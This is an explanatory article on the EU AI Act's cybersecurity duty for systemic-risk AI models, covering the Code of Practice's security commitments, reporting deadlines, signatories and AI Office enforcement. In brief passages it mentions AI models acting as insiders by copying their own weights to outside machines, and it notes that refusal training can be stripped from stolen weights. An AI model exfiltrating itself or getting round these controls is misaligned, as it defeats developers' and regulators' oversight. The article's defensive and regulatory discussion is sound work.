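# The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty for systemic-risk AI models, and who checks that developers meet it

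## What the AI Act requires, of whom, and which bodies are involved

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A smaller set concerns the large models on which companies build those products, and Article 55 adds further duties for the developers of the most capable models. One of these duties is to protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft, leaks and intrusion. The clause that creates this duty is one line long, and the legislators did not specify how much protection is enough or how to find out whether a company has it. As a result, there is disagreement about who should check.

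### What a thief would take

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly during training to improve the model's output. Training a leading model takes months and a data centre full of specialised chips, but copying the finished weights takes only as long as moving a large file. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on other hardware without the developer's involvement.

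Someone who steals a model's weights does not get most of the developer's safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may open an account, logs that reveal misuse and the power to ban users all depend on the developer's own servers. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the weights. But a modest amount of further training on examples of compliance can remove the refusals at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The loss is permanent because the developer cannot correct or switch off a copy on someone else's machines, and its promises about how carefully it runs the model do not cover that copy.

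### Which models, and which companies

The duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The annotated copy of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the legal definitions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Systemic risk is a risk specific to models with "high-impact capabilities". It must be able to spread at scale and be significant for the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

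The working test for both terms is the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

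A provider that reaches this threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals state that providers are expected to know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold, because training on this scale takes so much planning. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite the computing used to train it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that protected its weights poorly while making its case would have been in breach during that time.

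The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The criteria in *Annex 13*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computing used. The Commission can also change the threshold. Its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the figure as under review in May 2026, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

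The Act calls the responsible company the provider. A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, but how far this exempts unreleased models is disputed. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

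The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its paperwork, but not if their model carries systemic risk, in which case they have the same security duty as other developers of such models. The duty still matters for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download, because those weights can be stolen before release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes security controls that last until the developer releases the model publicly or retires it.

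### The wording of the duty

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the systemic-risk model and its "physical infrastructure". The article does not define "adequate". The closest explanation is in recital 115, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and give the reasoning behind it. Recitals create no obligations by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

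The European Commission's *Recital 115* page begins with the risks: accidental leakage, unauthorised release, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. Accidental leakage can happen without an attacker, for example when an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the internet or a partner company loses a copy it was entitled to hold. In an unauthorised release, someone with legitimate access deliberately publishes the weights or hands them over, and defences aimed only at outsiders will not stop that person. Cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft overlap but are not the same. An intruder may copy the weights, run the model on the developer's own computers with stolen credentials, or tamper with the training of the next model.

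The same sentence of the recital also lists the circumvention of safety measures, which fits less easily under cybersecurity. Usually this means that a user persuades a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. No files are stolen when this happens, and it may happen daily even at a company with excellent security. Still, the legislators listed it alongside theft, so a provider that treats Article 55(1)(d) only as a duty to protect its servers reads it more narrowly than recital 115 supports.

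The things to secure are model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. "Algorithms" presumably means the methods and code a company uses to train its models. A rival who has those must still pay for the training but can skip much of the research. Servers matter because a running model's weights are held in memory, where they are readable unless special hardware hides them. Encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. An attacker could also copy the data sets, or alter them to plant faults in the next model the company trains.

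The recital suggests operational security measures, specific cybersecurity policies, "adequate technical and established solutions", and cyber and physical access controls. Physical controls matter because someone who can reach the servers may not need to hack them.

These provisions are loosely worded. Protection "could be facilitated" by these measures, it should cover the model's whole lifecycle "if appropriate", and the controls should suit the circumstances and the risks. A company can comply without taking every listed measure, and taking them all does not guarantee compliance. The European Commission describes the duty's purpose as preventing "theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that earlier work had paid little attention to the Act's cybersecurity rules,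 and identifies legal shortcomings in Article 55 and in the separate rule for high-risk systems.

### How a provider can show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers several ways to show compliance. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once one exists for this duty, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must start by assuming it complies, so far as the standard covers the duty.

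Until then, providers may rely on the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document written by independent experts, which the Commission and the member states have confirmed as an adequate tool. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the detailed security measures, including, as the security association ASIS International notes, measures against insiders. A provider that uses neither a standard nor the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate.

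Signing the Code gives a developer less legal certainty than following a standard would. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. It therefore removes the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. A signatory has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find its argument insufficient.

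The Act's confidentiality rules cover any information that providers hand over under Article 55, including trade secrets. These rules matter more than usual for the cybersecurity duty, because a full description of a company's defences would help attackers get past them.

### The dates, and the other cybersecurity rule

The Act's other cybersecurity rule, Article 15, is easy to confuse with Article 55. It applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning products in sensitive uses or products that fall under existing EU safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The rule is mainly meant to stop outsiders from changing how a product behaves through corrupted training data, corrupted components or inputs designed to cause mistakes, though it also covers attacks on confidentiality.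 Article 15 would apply if an attacker tricked a hospital's diagnostic software into missing tumours, while Article 55 would apply if a copy of a leading model's weights ended up on a criminal group's server. A company that develops a systemic-risk model and also sells a high-risk product that runs on it must comply with both.

A high-risk system also counts as compliant with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Parliament and Council added it to the AI Act in 2026. It does not apply to Article 55.

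The Omnibus also postponed parts of the AI Act that concern high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the dates for general-purpose models come from Articles 113(b) and 111(3). The Omnibus amended other parts of both articles but left these two provisions unchanged.

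| Date | What begins | Changed by the 2026 Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 duties for models newly placed on the EU market | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines | No |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 55 duties for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Yes, previously 2 August 2026 |
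| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | Yes, previously 2 August 2027 |

From August 2025 to August 2026, the security duty applied without penalties. The European Commission promised that during that year it would treat signatories of the Code who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It can now use its enforcement powers, including fines. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models, so a company may now owe the duty for its newest model but not yet for one it released in early 2025, even if the weights of both are stored in the same data centre.

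### The bodies involved

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In law, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models, as the European Parliament and Council restated in 2026, so no national regulator can bring its own case under Article 55.

Member states designate national competent authorities to apply the Act, chiefly to AI systems. These authorities have a small role with general-purpose models. They receive reports of serious incidents where appropriate, and they can ask the AI Office to request documentation on their behalf. The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks.

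ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, gives advice, supports cooperation between member states and prepares certification schemes. Member states also have their own cybersecurity authorities, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. These are not automatically competent authorities under the AI Act, though a state may give one agency both jobs. Article 55, which sets the cybersecurity duty, does not mention ENISA or the national cybersecurity authorities.

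### Testing the model and testing the company

The testing requirement in Article 55 applies to the model. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model and to conduct and document adversarial testing of it. Under Recital 114, the testers may be the provider's own staff or independent outsiders. They question the model, give it tools and try to make it do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer, to learn what it could do to others.

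A security test targets the company to find out how well it protects the model. The testers send staff deceptive emails, look for badly configured servers, and check whether an employee with ordinary access can copy the weights and whether anyone notices. Point (d) does not require such a test.

Practitioners call both exercises red-teaming, which invites confusion because little carries over from one to the other. Someone skilled at getting dangerous chemistry information out of a chatbot may know nothing about data-centre networks. Testing a model may require only an ordinary user account, but attacking a company's live systems without its permission is a crime. A provider could also publish hundreds of pages of model evaluations without giving any evidence of whether a competent intruder could steal the weights.

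Evaluations of the model are relevant to its security because they show how much harm its theft or leak could do. Recital 115 ties protection to "the risks involved", and losing a model that gives real help to someone planning an attack is more dangerous than losing one that does not. The same evaluations can also reveal that a model is good at hacking, in which case its developer has to consider how to defend the weights against attackers who use similar models.

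## The security commitments in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how much protection is "adequate", and developers find the detail in the Code of Practice. The Code has three chapters, published on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic-risk models. Nine independent experts wrote that chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, with a glossary and four appendices. Commitment 6 covers security, and Appendix 4 lists the concrete protections that go with it. Other commitments determine what the AI Office learns about those protections and when.

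### What Commitment 6 covers, and for how long

Signatories promise the adequate level of cybersecurity that Article 55 already requires for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Commitment 6, this protection must also keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level.

Under Commitment 4, each signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, such as how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. The signatory must explain why the risk at a given tier is acceptable and include a margin for error in case safeguards fail. It may not continue to develop, sell or use a model that fails these criteria. A company therefore measures its security against its own standard,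 which it must justify to the AI Office.

Commitment 6 leaves out one item in recital 115, the circumvention of safety measures. Samwald and colleagues place this under Commitment 5, which requires safeguards that hold up when users try to talk a model out of its refusals or retrain it. A signatory therefore handles stolen files and manipulated chatbots under different commitments, and its security team may not be involved with the chatbots.

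Commitment 6 applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including its development, though how far the legal duty reaches before release is disputed. The commitment ends when the signatory publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. Taking a model off the market does not end it, so a signatory that stopped selling a model two years ago but still has the weights on a backup drive must keep protecting that drive.

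### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Presumably this is because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Breaking into a company costs money and risks arrest, and the downloadable model would serve most criminal purposes better.

The exemption covers only models that are inferior to the best open model, so a model that equals it is not exempt. The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the open model must also be in that class. The comparison applies to each version of a model separately. If a company's small, cheap version qualified for the exemption but its full version did not, the company would still have to guard the full version.

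Commitment 6 does not explain how to establish that one model is inferior to another. A company's model might be worse than an open model at mathematics, programming and translation but better at planning laboratory work with viruses. It would be inferior on average across many tests, but an attacker who stole it would still gain something new. To treat a new model as being as safe as an older one, Appendix 2 requires it to score no higher on each relevant benchmark, but Commitment 6 has no comparable test. The chapter's recitals state that signatories interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. This favours the stricter reading, under which a model that leads in a dangerous field is not inferior.

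Other companies' decisions can also remove a model from the commitment. If a rival publishes the weights of a stronger model, the signatory's weaker model becomes exempt that day. The exemption is unlikely to lapse unless the signatory improves its model enough to overtake the open one, because nobody can recall published weights.

Article 55 does not include Commitment 6's exemption. A provider whose model is exempt from Commitment 6 still has the legal duty if the model carries systemic risk. The provider can make a good case that light protection is adequate for a model less capable than one anyone can download for free, but the Commission does not have to accept it.

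### The Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must write a Security Goal that states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

Samwald and colleagues define the outside attackers as a group with roughly the capability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The attackers already have extensive infrastructure, such as servers from which to launch attacks, but no foothold inside the company. If the operation lasted six months, €1 million would come to about €100,000 per person, which would pay for a professional criminal team but is far less than a large state's intelligence service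 could spend.

The glossary's broad definition of insiders includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, senior managers and members of the research team. It also covers accidental leaks and AI models that act against the company, for instance by copying their own weights to an outside machine. Accidental and deliberate acts are grouped together because either can give unauthorised people access to the weights.

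These two groups are the minimum. Measure 6.1 does not mention states, so whether a signatory has to plan for a foreign intelligence service depends on whether it "expects" one. A company could hardly claim to expect no interest from states in a model with serious military uses, but the wording lets the company decide first. People disagree about how far the Goal should go and how it relates to the security levels proposed by the RAND Corporation.

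### Objectives, measures and substitutes

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to put in place the protections needed to meet their Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix is a minimum, so a company with an ambitious Goal may need to go well beyond it.

Most entries in Appendix 4 pair an objective with a measure that serves it. For example, one objective is to lower the risk that an attacker exploits software flaws, and the measure is to install updates regularly. If a measure does not suit the way a company is organised or its computers are set up, the company may use another that achieves the same objective.

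Signatories may also introduce protections in stages as a model's capabilities grow. A model early in its training, when it can barely write a coherent paragraph, doesn't need the same defences as the finished product. The company does have to notice when the model becomes dangerous, so Measure 1.2 requires it to run quick tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training. If those points are too far apart, the model's abilities could outgrow its protections before the company notices.

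### Protecting the network

The first part of Appendix 4 describes security that any well-run company should have. Several of its measures are meant to keep strangers off the network. Staff sign in with multi-factor authentication, which means a password plus a second proof of identity such as a physical key, and do not share accounts or devices. Under the 802.1x standard, the network connects a device only after it has identified itself. Under a "zero trust" design, the company's systems check every request, even one from a computer inside the office. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and visitors get a separate network.

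The remaining general measures guard against ordinary ways of breaking into a company's systems. Signatories filter emails for suspicious links and attachments, set rules for USB sticks and other removable media, and keep software up to date. These measures aren't specific to AI, and a determined team with €1 million would expect to find all of them in place. But the more elaborate measures in the rest of the appendix are much less useful if a company skips these basics, since an attacker who can log in as a senior engineer may not need to break any encryption.

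### Protecting the weights themselves

The second part concerns "unreleased model parameters". A model's weights count as unreleased if the company keeps them on its own servers, even if it sells access to the model over the internet.

A signatory must keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores a copy of the weights. Companies keep many copies of a large model, because each group of servers that answers users' questions needs its own and researchers make more for experiments. Without a register, a company cannot tell that it has lost a copy. Devices that hold the weights must also raise an alert when someone copies the weights to a machine the company does not manage, such as a personal laptop.

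Signatories commit to encrypting the model weights in storage and whenever they move them, with "at least 256-bit security". An attacker guessing the key would face about 10^77 possibilities, too many for any computer to try, so stealing the key is more practical. Appendix 4 therefore specifies storing the key on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that keeps secrets where the computer's ordinary software cannot read them.

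Two further measures protect the weights while the model runs, when encryption of the stored file no longer helps. Signatories decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so that no readable copy remains on a disk. They also use confidential computing "as appropriate", which relies on processors with an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine cannot read. Before anyone sends the weights there, the hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running inside, a step called attestation. A thief with full control of the server would then still be unable to read the weights, if the hardware works as intended.

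Under the last item, only staff who need to be in a data centre may enter, and the company regularly inspects these sites for people and devices that should not be there.

### Limiting who and what can reach the weights

Engineers load a model's weights into the software that serves customers, researchers inspect them, and automated tools test them. These uses are legitimate, but the weights could leak through any of the people or programs involved. Under the third part of Appendix 4, signatories explicitly authorise each person and piece of software with access to the weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and review the list at least every six months. Signatories can then identify people who no longer need access, such as a researcher who has moved to another team but can still open the files.

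Security staff or automated tools check the software that handles the weights for flaws. The company limits how many people can access the weights without going through a protected interface, and how fast data can leave through the protected interfaces. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief can copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Through an interface limited to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes more than eleven days, during which somebody may notice.

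One part of the appendix covers insider threats. Signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control that access. They train staff to recognise and report insider threats. For threats from the model itself, they use sandboxes, closed-off computing environments in which a model can run code or operate tools without reaching the rest of the network. They also check training data for signs of tampering.

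That check is the only entry in Appendix 4 on training data, and no entry deals specifically with algorithms, although Recital 115 lists both among the things to protect. The Code's security measures are mainly about model weights. The general network measures give training data and algorithms some protection, but a signatory could follow Appendix 4 closely and still lose its training methods to a researcher who photographs a whiteboard.

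### Checking that the protections work

The fifth part of Appendix 4 requires signatories to obtain assurance that their defences meet the Security Goal. Its measures include independent reviews of a company's security, only where its own expertise is inadequate, and a bug bounty programme, which rewards members of the public for reporting flaws in internet-facing systems. Companies also need a secure channel through which anyone can report a problem.

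The signatory also conducts frequent red-teaming, in which skilled testers attack the company's own network and buildings. It tests the integrity of its personnel from time to time. The Code does not specify a method, but one would be to have an actor offer an engineer money for a file. The signatory installs at least one of two types of monitoring tool on all networks and devices. Endpoint detection and response software watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour, and an intrusion detection system does the same for network traffic. A security team has to monitor the alerts and respond to them.

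The Code qualifies its commitments on reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties with the phrase "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", but not those on the register of copies, the six-monthly access checks and the background checks. A regulator judging compliance can ask for the date of the last access check and see whether it was more than six months ago, but "frequent" red-teaming could mean every month or once a year, and either reading could be defended.

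### What the AI Office receives, and when

Signatories describe their security in two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework is the company's general policy for managing systemic risks across its models, and the Model Report covers a particular model. Signatories also report serious incidents.

| Document | What it contains on security | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, and each update | Security measures required at each risk tier, in outline | Within 5 business days of confirmation |
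| Model Report | The Security Goal, the protections in place, how they meet the Goal, and reasons for any substitutes | By the day the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
| Updated Model Report | The same information, revised, with a list of changes | Within 5 business days of confirmation |
| First report on a serious breach | What happened, the harm, and the company's response | Within 5 days of learning of the model's involvement |
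| Further incident reports | Additional findings, including the root cause | At least every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

A company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a new systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. To confirm it, the company must get the approvals its own rules require. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reads the rules on the Framework's contents as requiring a description of how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which would include security. That seems right, though the description need only be "high-level".

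Under Measure 7.3, a signatory describes in its Model Report its Security Goal and all the protections it has implemented. It explains how these protections meet the Goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights. If it has replaced an Appendix 4 measure, it must justify the substitute. Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

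A signatory may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report immediately. The interim report must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and whether the model changes the general risk landscape, but it does not have to include the Measure 7.3 description. A model may therefore be on the EU market for up to three weeks before the AI Office has a full account of how its developer protects the weights.

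Signatories must update the report if something undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For their most capable models, they must also provide an update at least every six months unless, for instance, the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month. The AI Office can ask for more at any time. Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions behind their security, and show them on request.

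Signatories may redact a Model Report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. This exception could matter for security in particular, because a company that works with its government's intelligence services to defend its data centres might be legally unable to describe those defences to a foreign regulator. Those defences could be the most important ones against state attackers. The measure on Frameworks has no such exception, though a Framework would rarely contain such detail.

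Signatories publish only summaries of both documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would help an attacker or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Reporting a theft

The deadline for reporting a serious incident under Measure 9.3 depends on the type of incident. A first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights by an intruder or by the model itself, and within two days for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These are calendar days, whereas the deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report are in business days. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national competent authorities. Samwald and colleagues do not list ENISA or the national cybersecurity authorities among the recipients.

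The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so the company cannot wait for proof. But a company cannot report a theft it does not detect, so the reporting rule works only as well as the monitoring tools in Appendix 4.

The definitions may also leave a gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority in any conflict. If a thief has copied the weights but not yet used them, a company could argue that no serious incident has occurred. That fits badly with Measure 9.3, where Samwald and colleagues explicitly list the copying of weights, and a signatory that relied on the argument would be taking a considerable risk.

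### An example

Suppose an invented company, Tarnwell, has trained a new model and intends to sell access to it over the internet from 6 April 2027. It runs the model on several thousand servers rented from a cloud company. After testing, Tarnwell places the model in the second of its four tiers for hacking ability, because the model finds software flaws quickly but cannot carry out a complete attack on its own.

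Tarnwell's Security Goal covers the two mandatory groups of attackers. The first is an outside team of ten with €1 million. The second is insiders, including the model itself and the cloud company's technicians, who have physical access to the servers. Tarnwell also expects attacks from criminal gangs with about five times that budget, because a model that finds software flaws is worth more to them than an ordinary company's files. It does not claim that it could stop a sustained operation by a major state, but it commits to revisiting this before it releases a model in the third tier.

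Tarnwell departs from Appendix 4 only in where it keeps its encryption keys. They are supposed to be on TPM chips, but these are part of rented servers that the cloud company maintains and constantly replaces, so the keys would be spread over thousands of machines. Tarnwell instead keeps its master key in hardware security modules, which are separate, tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally and never release it. It has locked them in its own cages. A server that needs the weights must first prove through attestation that it is running approved software. It then gets a temporary key that works only on that server. The weights still have 256-bit encryption.

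In its Model Report, Tarnwell has to show that its substitute for TPM chips meets the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights in storage and in transit. The AI Office needs to know whether the substitute works, so it would not be enough to write that hardware security modules are common in the industry or that TPM chips were inconvenient. A good justification would trace how a key travels from the module to a server, cite the modules' security certification, and report what happened when hired testers spent six weeks trying to extract a key with a technician's level of access. It would also admit that an attacker who took over the approved software on a server could use the temporary key while it was valid, and that Tarnwell relies on confidential computing and its copying alerts to limit the damage.

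Tarnwell's board confirms the Framework on Monday 1 March, so the AI Office must have it by Monday 8 March. The Model Report is due on 6 April, the day of the launch. If the AI Office accepts an interim report that day, Tarnwell has until 27 April to send the rest, including everything about the keys. On Thursday 10 June an alert shows that someone has moved a complete copy of the weights to an unknown machine. Tarnwell's staff confirm it that afternoon and have until Tuesday 15 June to send a first report, because the weekend counts. Their analysis of the root cause can follow later.

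### What a signature is worth

A provider signs the Code by sending the Commission a form signed by someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a signature signals an intention to adhere to the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version.

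Signing the Code mostly gives companies a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter. The Commission gave the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as its example of what signatories might need time to build during the first, lenient year.

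The Code does not settle whether a company complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the chapter that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. A signatory could implement every measure in Appendix 4 and still have its model weights stolen through an unforeseen vulnerability, and the European Commission could then find its protection inadequate for the risks involved. Failing to follow a measure is also not automatically a breach of the Act, because the Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations of its own.

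Providers that have not signed the Code must report to the AI Office what they have done to comply. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it could serve as a minimum standard that shapes expectations globally.

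### Who has signed

The Commission publishes a list of signatories, which in September 2026 had 21 names plus xAI.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
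| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

The list of signatories has become shorter. Kroet (2025), a Euronews reporter, counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission gives no reason for the departures and notes that new signatures can take time to appear. The large American developers that joined at the beginning remain on the list. On 11 October 2026, Arab 48's Arabic-language report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) again named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

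The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have taken on Commitment 6 in practice, because the Commission expects the Safety and Security chapter to matter only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who wrote the chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in 2025. Many signatories make smaller or more specialised models, and their signatures are not evidence of how well they protect their weights.

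xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It made the same security commitments as OpenAI and Google, but it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in its own way. As a signatory, it can take part in the discussions of the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that works on applying the Code consistently. The taskforce discussed the safety and security chapter at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

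Meta announced a week after the Code came out that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties for developers and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). His complaint was about the whole Code, and it is only partly convincing on cybersecurity. Commitment 6 repeats the Act's own standard and lets companies replace the listed measures, but a promise to register every copy of the weights or to check access lists twice a year is more specific than anything in Article 55. If Meta places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it owes the same duty as the signatories. It would have to persuade the AI Office that its protection is adequate, probably by comparing it with the Code measure by measure.

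## The view that the AI Office can check compliance with the powers it has

A provider has to persuade the AI Office that its security is adequate, whether or not it has signed the Code. One view is therefore that the AI Office already has the job of checking. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel providers to answer questions and give it access to their models, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. The Commission takes this view, and according to its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has set up the structures and skills it needs to use these powers.

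### One supervisor for the whole Union

Article 88, reprinted on the law firm site activeMind.legal, gives the Commission sole authority over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can ask the Commission to use its powers if they need this for their own tasks.

With a single supervisor, companies do not have to satisfy 27 different opinions on what counts as adequate. Having one supervisor may also be safer, since every extra agency that holds a full account of a company's defences is another place to steal it from. The AI Office can also compare companies, because every signatory of the safety chapter sends it Model Reports. If four developers can explain how they would notice someone copying their model's weights and a fifth cannot, the AI Office can see the difference. A national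 agency that dealt only with the fifth might assume its answer was normal.

Since August 2025 the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Providers have good reason to answer informal questions properly, because a binding request may come next.

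### How the AI Office hears of a problem

Article 89, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and with any approved code they follow, without waiting for a complaint. But the Office, in Brussels, will rarely be the first to learn that a company in California has left its model weights exposed, so it matters who can report such problems to it.

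Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have a legal right to complain. They must give reasons, describe the facts, name the provisions they think the model's provider has infringed and supply that provider's point of contact. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (31 July 2026) invites complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the cybersecurity duty. These companies usually reach the model through an interface and cannot see the servers behind it, but they might notice the effects of a theft, such as an unknown firm selling what looked like the same model at a tenth of the price.

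Everyone else has a harder time complaining. The European Commission runs a general complaints tool for individuals and organisations, but its *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A security researcher who found a folder of unprotected weights could not use it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggests another route. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, and the authority must take the complaint into account and can then ask the Commission to act. The institute says this reading is unconfirmed, because the article may cover only complaints about AI systems.

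An employee is probably the most promising source of information about weak security, since only someone inside the company is likely to know, for example, that nobody has reviewed the access list for a year. The Commission launched a whistleblower tool in July 2026. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* quotes a Finnish lawyer who describes the tool as secure, anonymous and open to eligible professionals.

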